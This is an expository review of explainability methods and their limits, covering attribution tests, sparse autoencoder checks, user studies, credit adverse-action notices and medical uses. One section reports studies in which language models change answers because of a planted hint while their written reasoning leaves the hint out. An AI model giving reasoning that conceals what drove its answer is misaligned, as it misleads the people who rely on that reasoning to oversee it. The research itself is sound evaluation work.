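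A stronger test is to build a model that is known to rely on a particular part of its input. Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. In one data set the picture always matched the caption, and the model trained on it used only the picture. In the other they replaced the picture at random 60% of the time, and the model learned to use only the caption. They showed 16 people explanations of the models and asked which half each model relied on.

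Out of 32 answers for each method, people were right 47% of the time with the gradient, 50% with the smoothed gradient and 53% with Integrated Gradients, about what guessing would give. They were right 88% of the time with an attribution that minimised infidelity for removing one half of the image. This method had a large advantage, though, because it was given the boundary between picture and caption. Much of its success may come from testing the model in a way that suits the task, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

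Planted features can also be used to test whether training improves explanations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies image classifiers trained on data with shortcuts, such as a background that goes with the correct class 95% of the time. Researchers try to reduce reliance on such shortcuts by adding a training goal that rewards explanations for pointing at the right part of the image. The study measured the results with six explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. This training improved plausibility, meaning how closely explanations match what a person would expect, more reliably than it improved faithfulness. In one setting with the background shortcut, the model became more accurate on randomised test images and relied more on the foreground, but the fidelity score fell for all six methods. A developer who judged the explanations only by how sensible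 they looked could have missed this drop.

### Sparse autoencoders

Attributions to input features say little about what happens inside a language model, where each word passes through the network as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A single number in it usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

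x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Most of the strengths z are zero for any given word. Ideally, each dictionary entry, called a latent, stands for one concept, such as legal language or a positive mood.

This method's training objective trades accuracy against brevity. Training minimises the squared error of the sum plus λ times the total of the strengths, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. For a single latent whose correct strength is a, the best value is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 2 shrinks to 1.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. Newer designs avoid the shrinking by fixing the number of active latents directly, but using fewer latents still leaves more of the activation out.

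Reconstructing activations with low error from a few latents also doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They set the autoencoders to the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all directions were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these three, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

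When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. With so many directions in 100 dimensions, the wrong ones can also add up to nearly the right activation. TopK succeeded in the easier case, so the failure isn't inevitable, but the reconstruction error didn't reveal it.

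Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues borrowed the idea of randomisation. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In the version that did best, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

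The restricted autoencoder reproduced 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal one. In another test, one language model describes each latent and a second uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.88 and the normal one 0.90. The restricted autoencoder did as well as the normal one or better in a test of whether one can edit a single fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

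Random directions generally work less well than learned ones. The restricted autoencoder can still learn a great deal, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in this model's space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The autoencoder can also learn when each latent should be active. When the directions were completely fixed, the share of variance explained fell to 58%, and the score for editing facts fell from between 0.72 and 0.74 to between 0.57 and 0.62. Fully random directions matched learned ones, at 0.70, only in a test that picks the single best latent for recognising a topic. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents will fit any topic by chance.

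A high score, the usual evidence for sparse autoencoders, can't establish that the latents are the model's own concepts if a heavily restricted autoencoder scores nearly as well as a normal one. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and suggest requiring new designs to clearly beat their baselines. They also cite a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents, which is a failure of retraining stability.

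### Chains of reasoning that leave out a hint

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not faithfully explain how they reached the answer. The most common test of faithfulness uses a planted hint. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B but its reasoning never mentions the professor, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by Chua and Evans, uses such a test, and several other papers have concluded from similar tests that written reasoning is often unfaithful.

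Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving a hint out of the chain of thought may show only that the stated reasoning is incomplete (in the ordinary sense, not that of the completeness axiom). A few sentences can't report everything that influenced a network's answer, but they may still be partially faithful, in the sense used earlier for short explanations.

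They first reproduced the usual result. Across three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, when a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They then applied other tests to that reasoning. One test replaces the chain of reasoning with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that hadn't mentioned the hint passed this test, and in one setting up to 60% did. Another test makes the model unlearn single steps of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the chains that they could test this way passed.

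Unlike the hint test, these tests measure whether the chain affects the answer, not whether it gives the real reason for the answer. A model might see the hint, write a persuasive argument for B without mentioning the professor, and then choose B because of that argument. The chain would pass both tests but still mislead someone who wanted to know about the professor's influence.

Zaman and Srivastava's causal analysis suggests that something like this happens. They compared the probability of the hinted answer across different combinations of question and chain. Suppose it is 0.1 with the original question and chain. If adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.4, the hint's direct effect is 0.3. If using the new chain without the hint raises it to 0.3, the indirect effect, through the chain, is 0.2. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all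 three small models, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. The chains therefore influenced the answer rather than just being added after the model had decided, but they give a reader little reassurance because they passed on the hint's influence without disclosing it.

Their most direct evidence for incompleteness comes from sampling many chains for each question. They take the chains that switch to the hinted answer and calculate the chance that at least one of k mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It hardly rose for any of the three when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or in marks beside the answers.

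A rise with k is weaker evidence than they suggest. They write that it fits incomplete reporting but not faithfulness that occurs at random, though random faithfulness would also produce a rise. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 chains would mention it 89% of the time. The contrast between kinds of hint is more informative, since it suggests that models can report some influences and not others. For someone who reads a single chain, the relevant result is the one at k = 1.

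Another problem is that the automatic judge used to detect mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the chains it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the chains that did. If it wrongly flagged just 5% of chains that didn't mention the hint, it would have a 56% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 16 such chains. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held, but this check doesn't address the sampling result.

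They repeated parts of the study on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The share of chains that left out the hint fell to 65% on one set of questions but otherwise remained high. In the 32-billion-parameter model, which its developers had trained to reason at length, the chain sometimes made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

So a missing hint shows that a reader can't rely on the chain to reveal what changed the answer, though it doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, examines whether training a model to do better on one such test also helps on others, and it also concludes that the tests capture different notions of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava warn that rewarding models for mentioning planted hints could teach them to mention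 those hints without making them any more likely to disclose other influences.

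## Experiments with and surveys of people who use explanations

A model's chain of reasoning that leaves out a hint the model was given misleads only readers who assume the reasoning would mention the hint. Researchers have used interviews, surveys and randomised experiments to study what people assume about explanations and whether explanations improve their decisions. Explanations rarely helped people notice that a model was wrong, and in several studies they made people more willing to accept its output anyway.

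### What data scientists read into a display

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Five got SHAP displays, and the other six got an additive model. An additive model is interpretable by design because it sums one function per feature, so a graph can show each feature's whole effect.

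The researchers had planted flaws in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike there. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six issues, yet rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

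Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Half saw real displays, and the rest saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged displays were less confident in the model, but they didn't rate the explanations as significantly less reasonable, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a high rating for deployment. With about 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a small difference.

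Only 5.6% of the answers counted described the score axis accurately in explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the graphs of single features. The 1.9% must be a share of only some of the answers, since three of the 197 participants would be 1.5% and four would be 2.0%. People with more machine-learning experience read the displays more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

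Compared with people who used SHAP, people who used the additive model answered more questions about the displays correctly, felt more confident in their understanding and found the task less demanding. This is some evidence for models that are interpretable by design. However, the two groups saw different styles of graph, and one of the researchers, Rich Caruana, had helped develop additive models of this kind.

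### Choosing between explanations that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. By disagreement they meant that the explanations had different top features, a different order of features or different signs for them. All but one thought the sizes of the numbers given to features couldn't be compared between methods.

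Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank in both. They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, the gradient and Integrated Gradients, on models for criminal-risk scores, credit risk, news articles and photographs. For news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored large regions of the image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

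Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The criminal-risk data have only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average and always at least 60%. Rank agreement can understate how similar two rankings are. If two methods rank five features in the same order, except that one puts the other's first feature last, no feature has the same position in both rankings and the score is 0 instead of 1.

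Much of the disagreement also arises because the methods measure different things. On the criminal-risk data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly. This can happen even with a linear model such as 2a + b. At a = 1 and b = 5, the gradient ranks a first, by 2 to 1, while the gradient times the value ranks b first, by 5 to 2. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more about complex models because the methods produce "differently false explanations", but true explanations can also disagree.

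In a second study, they showed pairs of explanations for the criminal-risk model to 25 people (24 elsewhere in the paper), 13 from universities and 12 from industry. When SHAP was one of the disagreeing methods, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults. If a medical model relies on the patient's ID number, for example, an explanation that shows this looks less plausible than one that doesn't.

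Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations. The figure is based on the 14 participants who said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two proposed using a measure such as faithfulness. Those two would still have to choose among measures, which also disagree.

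*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In the earlier example of models A and B, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly if they use the same baseline, but neither shows whether a pay rise would help the applicant.

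### Looking for a flaw nobody has mentioned

The newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues suggests that explanations can expose unsuspected flaws. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers they had trained to rely on a planted signal, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When they added the signal to an image that the model had put in another class, a flawed model switched to the class linked to the signal more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a sound model.

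They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user specifies. The median ratings were:

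| | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the flawed model. This is right if a rating of 3 counts as undecided, but it leaves out a small effect. Unwarned people using SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating one point below the sound one's, while unwarned people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. This difference may be noise, though, since warned people who saw only predictions gave the flawed model the higher rating. Only warned people using TCAV clearly rejected the flawed model, and TCAV works only if someone already suspects the right concept.

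Adebayo and colleagues compared the SmoothGrad maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On dog pictures containing the tag, SmoothGrad scored 0.76 for the flawed model and 0.73 for the sound model, which ignored the tag. Someone who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't tell from the map whether the model relies on it.

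*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) counters that some methods may reveal unknown signals, and proposes a score for comparing how well they do so. But people may not notice a difference that shows up in a score.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians might spot a model's mistakes more easily than most participants in such studies, because they know more about their cases. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each saw nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and had to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them received the model's predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps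 over the chest X-ray.

The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without a model, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also trained biased models, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models' predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that Jabbour and colleagues found was not statistically significant.

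These heat maps contained a clue, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone still has to work out that the model is using the patient's age, and then decide to discount the prediction.

Other experts also gained little from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the map after the prediction, so it could change only judgments that the prediction had already influenced. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 non-experts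 rated counterfactual explanations above LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these ratings don't show that the explanations would improve their decisions.

### People who can see the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) ruled out unfaithful explanations, a possible cause of some of these failures, by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The first three experiments also compared a two-feature model with an eight-feature one. Every version gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so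 any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, people who saw the clear two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations when calculated from the reported statistics. But they didn't follow the model's ordinary predictions more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, apparently because they had too much to read.

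The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this coefficient gave estimates closer to that price than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which used lower prices.

The gap disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, at about 0.35 standard deviations, but was not significant when a message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. Their participants were laypeople pricing apartments, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently.

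A linear model is interpretable by design, and its coefficients are a completely faithful explanation, but people still missed its mistakes. The coefficients did help the researchers, who could see from them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and chose the test apartments accordingly. Transparency may be more useful to someone who inspects a model before deployment than to someone who uses it for repeated decisions.

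### More agreement with right and wrong advice

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by language models to read like arguments made people rely more on an AI's predictions but didn't make their decisions meaningfully more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and people took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive. The study cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which also found that explanations based on features or rules often add no benefit over predictions alone.

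*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had people answer difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose across the stages even though the explanations didn't improve their accuracy. The study is small, as its test statistics imply about 27 sets of scores, presumably one per participant.

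A third study found a benefit, but an ambiguous one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which is not a significant change. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how often the advice is right. If p is the share of correct advice, the share of appropriate responses changes by

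4.7p − 2.3(1 − p) percentage points

If both estimates are accurate, explanations produce a gain of about 3 points when three-quarters of the advice is correct, and a loss when less than about a third is correct. Any message that made people slightly more willing to accept advice would have a similar effect, and the study warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

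Like the older studies, all three found that explanations don't help people catch errors. In the first and third, explanations increased reliance on ordinary correct predictions, whereas visible coefficients in the apartment experiments did not. Perhaps this is because a written rationale gives reasons to accept a prediction, while a coefficient only shows how the model computed it.

### Separating help from persuasion

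Some experiments can't distinguish between an explanation that helps people judge advice and one that merely persuades them to follow it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants trust the advice more would have improved their accuracy.

Studies with experts are also often small. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* is a preregistered, randomised experiment on radiology cases, but it divides 101 physicians into four groups of 23 to 30. An experiment with groups of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, far larger than most of the effects described here.

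A better check is to give some people false explanations without telling them, as Kaur and colleagues did. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* does this with clinicians by shuffling the reasons attached to the AI's recommended insulin doses in 10 cases. If the shuffled reasons help as much as the real ones, the benefit can't come from the content of the reasons.

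A user study can't show that an explanation was faithful to the model. A false explanation can improve people's decisions by persuading them to accept good advice, and people may get no help from a true explanation if they don't understand it, so researchers have to test faithfulness on the model itself.

Explanations have helped when they fitted a specific task, as in the picture-and-caption test by Yeh and colleagues. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), people did a task that required them to anticipate how a model's output would change. They needed 8.00 steps on average with a model trained to have better local explanations, compared with 11.45 with an ordinary model. The explanations were still post-hoc, but the researchers had changed the model to improve them.

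## How explanations are specified and sold in credit, medicine and science

A lender in the United States that turns down a loan application has to give its reasons, in a letter called an adverse action notice. Congress added this requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, partly on the theory that creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The reasons should also help applicants see where they fell short and spot errors in their records. As some lenders have moved from simple scorecards to machine learning, researchers and software companies have proposed using attributions to write the notices.

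### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on notices, the stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as "age of automobile". The rules don't set a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks giving more than four is unlikely to help.

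A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the time was too short. A lender that lists only "income" makes no claim about whether a higher income would have helped, so it avoids the mistake about direction that Bilodeau and colleagues warn of, but it also gives the applicant less to act on.

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can rank the factors differently. If an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 10 for card use, and people who barely passed average 30 and 25, the shortfalls are 10 and 15, so card use comes first. If all applicants average 40 and 28, the shortfalls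 are 20 and 18, so payment history comes first. A notice with four reasons would probably include both factors, so the change in order often won't affect the letter, but it will when there is room for only one of them.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. That is true of a scorecard, which adds up points, but not of a model in which the effect of card use depends on the length of the credit history. A lender using the second kind of model needs a rule for dividing the total score among the factors.

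In June 2022 the CFPB issued Circular 2022-03 on decisions based on complex algorithms. According to Shanklin and colleagues' summary, the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to such decisions. A second circular covered the proper use of the sample forms in Regulation B. The CFPB has since withdrawn both. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page dates the first withdrawal to May 12, 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second circular among the documents withdrawn.

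The duties that the circulars interpreted still exist, so a bank that uses a neural network must still give its applicants accurate reasons. The statute and the official commentary remain. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, but Shanklin and colleagues note that it left the notice requirements in place.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

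Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to find those reasons for a model with interactions. They worked at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. Their model estimates a probability of default, p, and the bank declines anyone above a threshold. They explain the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because such models usually take a simpler form on that scale. The procedure has four steps:

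1. Group related features into factors that make sense to an applicant, such as credit history.
2. Pick a reference, a profile that the bank would approve.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors, using Baseline Shapley. This is Shapley's rule with the reference's values filled in for any factor that counts as missing.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

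With two factors, the bank runs the model on four profiles. Here is an invented example:

| Card use | Credit history | Log-odds of default |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 1 |
| Reference's | Applicant's | −2 |
| Applicant's | Reference's | −1 |
| Reference's | Reference's | −3 |

The log-odds gap to explain between the applicant and the reference is 4. Switching card use to the reference's value lowers the log-odds by 3 if credit history is still the applicant's and by 2 if it is already the reference's, so card use gets the average, 2.5. Switching credit history lowers the log-odds by 2 if done first and by 1 if done second, so credit history gets 1.5.

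This method needs no local approximation. Nair and colleagues point out that LIME fits a straight line near the applicant, which won't work if the approved profile is far away. If the model is additive and the bank averages the shares over everyone who barely passed, this method also gives the same shortfalls as the CFPB's first method.

Whether Baseline Shapley is tractable depends on the model. They call it tractable because it only requires running the model, but with 20 factors and no restriction on how the factors interact, there are about a million profiles to run. If the factors interact only in pairs, there are 760, four for each of the 190 pairs.

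Nair and colleagues also discuss requiring the model to be monotone, so that, for example, more missed payments never lower the estimated risk. This is probably more useful than Shapley's rule to an applicant who wants to know which direction to change an input, because the bank knows the direction before it computes any attribution. The requirement also rules out a model like B, whose output rises with income and then falls.

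### Which choices the setting justifies

Nair and colleagues say that any reference will work. This is right in that the shares always add up to the gap, but a factor that is the same for the applicant and the reference always gets a share of zero. If the bank compares an applicant who has missed three payments with an approved customer who has also missed three, the explanation leaves out missed payments.

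Shanklin and colleagues ask which choices in the procedure can be justified by the purpose of a notice, and they find good grounds for using a reference close to the passing score. They reason that this is suitable because the notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, the CFPB's first method uses people near the passing score, and an applicant learns more from comparison with the standard they missed than with an ideal customer. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues' illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

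Even among people near the passing score, the choice of whom to compare an applicant with can change the main reason a lender gives, with the same applicant and model. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of their available credit. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who barely passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap. Credit use contributed most when the comparison was limited to those with delinquency histories more like the applicant's, who used 27% of their credit on average. The broad sample is closer to the CFPB's wording, but the CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar, so a lender has some room to choose.

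Sudjianto and Burakov also separate the reason for a score from evidence about the applicant. Suppose people with a given record default 10% of the time, but 20% if they also have this applicant's card balances. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the balances are evidence of risk. But if two fields in the record show the same missed payment, the second adds no evidence once the lender knows the first, though the model may still use both in the score. An adverse action notice explains the score, so a credit analyst who reads it as a list of what makes the applicant risky is misreading it.

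Some features also have to change together. Card use is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only the balance produces an impossible record. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat all three as one block.

Shanklin and colleagues find less support for the way Shapley's rule divides joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley's rule splits the 4 equally between history and card use, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Correcting either the history or the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4. An applicant who needed a drop of 3.5 to pass could therefore get it by correcting either omitted factor, but not by correcting only one of the factors on the notice. If the applicant's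 card balance was recorded wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the procedure needs a further argument for why shares of the gap should decide what a notice contains. A bank could also check which single corrections would reverse the decision for each applicant, so that it doesn't rely on one ranking.

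### What the axioms guarantee a buyer

The documentation of the SHAP software library describes it as a game-theoretic approach to explaining the output of any machine-learning model. Nair and colleagues likewise appeal to the axioms that single out Shapley's rule. Neither claim is wrong, but the axioms don't determine the choice of reference, and the missed-payments example shows that this choice can remove a factor from the explanation. Two banks that use the same model and advertise Shapley-based reasons could therefore send the same applicant different letters if they chose different references.

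Other commercial tools are harder to check. The lending platform Upstart and the software companies H2O.ai and Fiddler have published material on explaining credit denials, but Shanklin and colleagues analyzed the Wells Fargo procedure because the others gave less detail. A lender choosing a product would learn more from a named reference population than from a list of axioms.

Caraker and colleagues say that DASH, their method of averaging over retrained models, gives regulators "a defensible explanation". But an adverse action notice has to explain one model's decision, and, as discussed earlier, the average may not describe that decision.

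### "No effect" in a study of cancer trials

Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, used Shapley values to study the rules for who can join a clinical trial. They recreated completed lung-cancer trials from patients' electronic records and varied these rules, such as limits on laboratory results. The rules were the "players" in the Shapley calculation, and the payoff was the hazard ratio for survival, which compares the death rate with the treatment to the death rate without it. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

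Bilodeau and colleagues quote their conclusion that Shapley values near zero "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio". This doesn't follow. Take two criteria, A and B, with these invented results:

| Criteria in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.75 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.85 |

Criterion A lowers the ratio by 0.05 if it is added first and raises it by 0.05 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. But dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria would lower the ratio from 0.85 to 0.80.

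Bilodeau and colleagues use the study to show how people misread attributions. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover the study, because it assumes features that can take many values, whereas a criterion is either in force or not. The cancellation in the table is enough to make the inference invalid, but it doesn't show that any criterion in the actual study had this problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested broader criteria directly by recreating the trials with them. On average, the number of eligible patients more than doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05. This result doesn't depend on any interpretation of Shapley values. It supports relaxing the criteria together, but it doesn't show that each criterion with a Shapley value near zero is harmless to relax by itself.

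### Whether medicine should require explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A heat map over a chest X-ray shows which areas influenced the model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the lung may assume that the model detected the same sign of pneumonia the doctor would look for, even if the model responded to something else in that area. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly, including on data from outside the institution that built them, and warn against making explainability a requirement for clinical use.

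The later experiment by Jabbour and colleagues fits the view of Ghassemi and colleagues, since heat maps didn't significantly protect clinicians from biased models. One reply is that testing can also miss faults, as it did with the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues. Testing at another hospital would catch many quirks of one hospital's data, but not a quirk that all the hospitals share. Another reply is that developers can use explanations to look for faults even if doctors shouldn't rely on them at the bedside. That seems right, provided the developers then test the model for the faults they suspect. Ghassemi and colleagues also argue mainly against post-hoc methods, so their argument is weaker against a model that is interpretable by design.

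Regulators have so far asked for explanations only when they are available. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a post in a newsletter on AI assurance, describes joint 2024 guidance on medical devices from US, Canadian and British regulators, which says manufacturers should communicate how a model reaches its outputs "when this information is available and easily understood". This wording doesn't require manufacturers to supply a misleading heat map, but it also doesn't help them decide whether an explanation is good enough to supply.

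### A true account of a model and a false account of the world

Scientists often explain a model hoping to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) list recent examples from fields including neuroscience, physics and economics. They argue that drawing conclusions about the phenomenon from the explanation requires more than an accurate model and a faithful explanation.

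Accuracy measures how well a model predicts, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation describes the model, but neither measures whether the model's reasoning matches what causes the outcome. A model that predicts storms from a barometer may be very accurate, and an explanation that credits the barometer is faithful. But pushing the needle down by hand would change the prediction without causing a storm.

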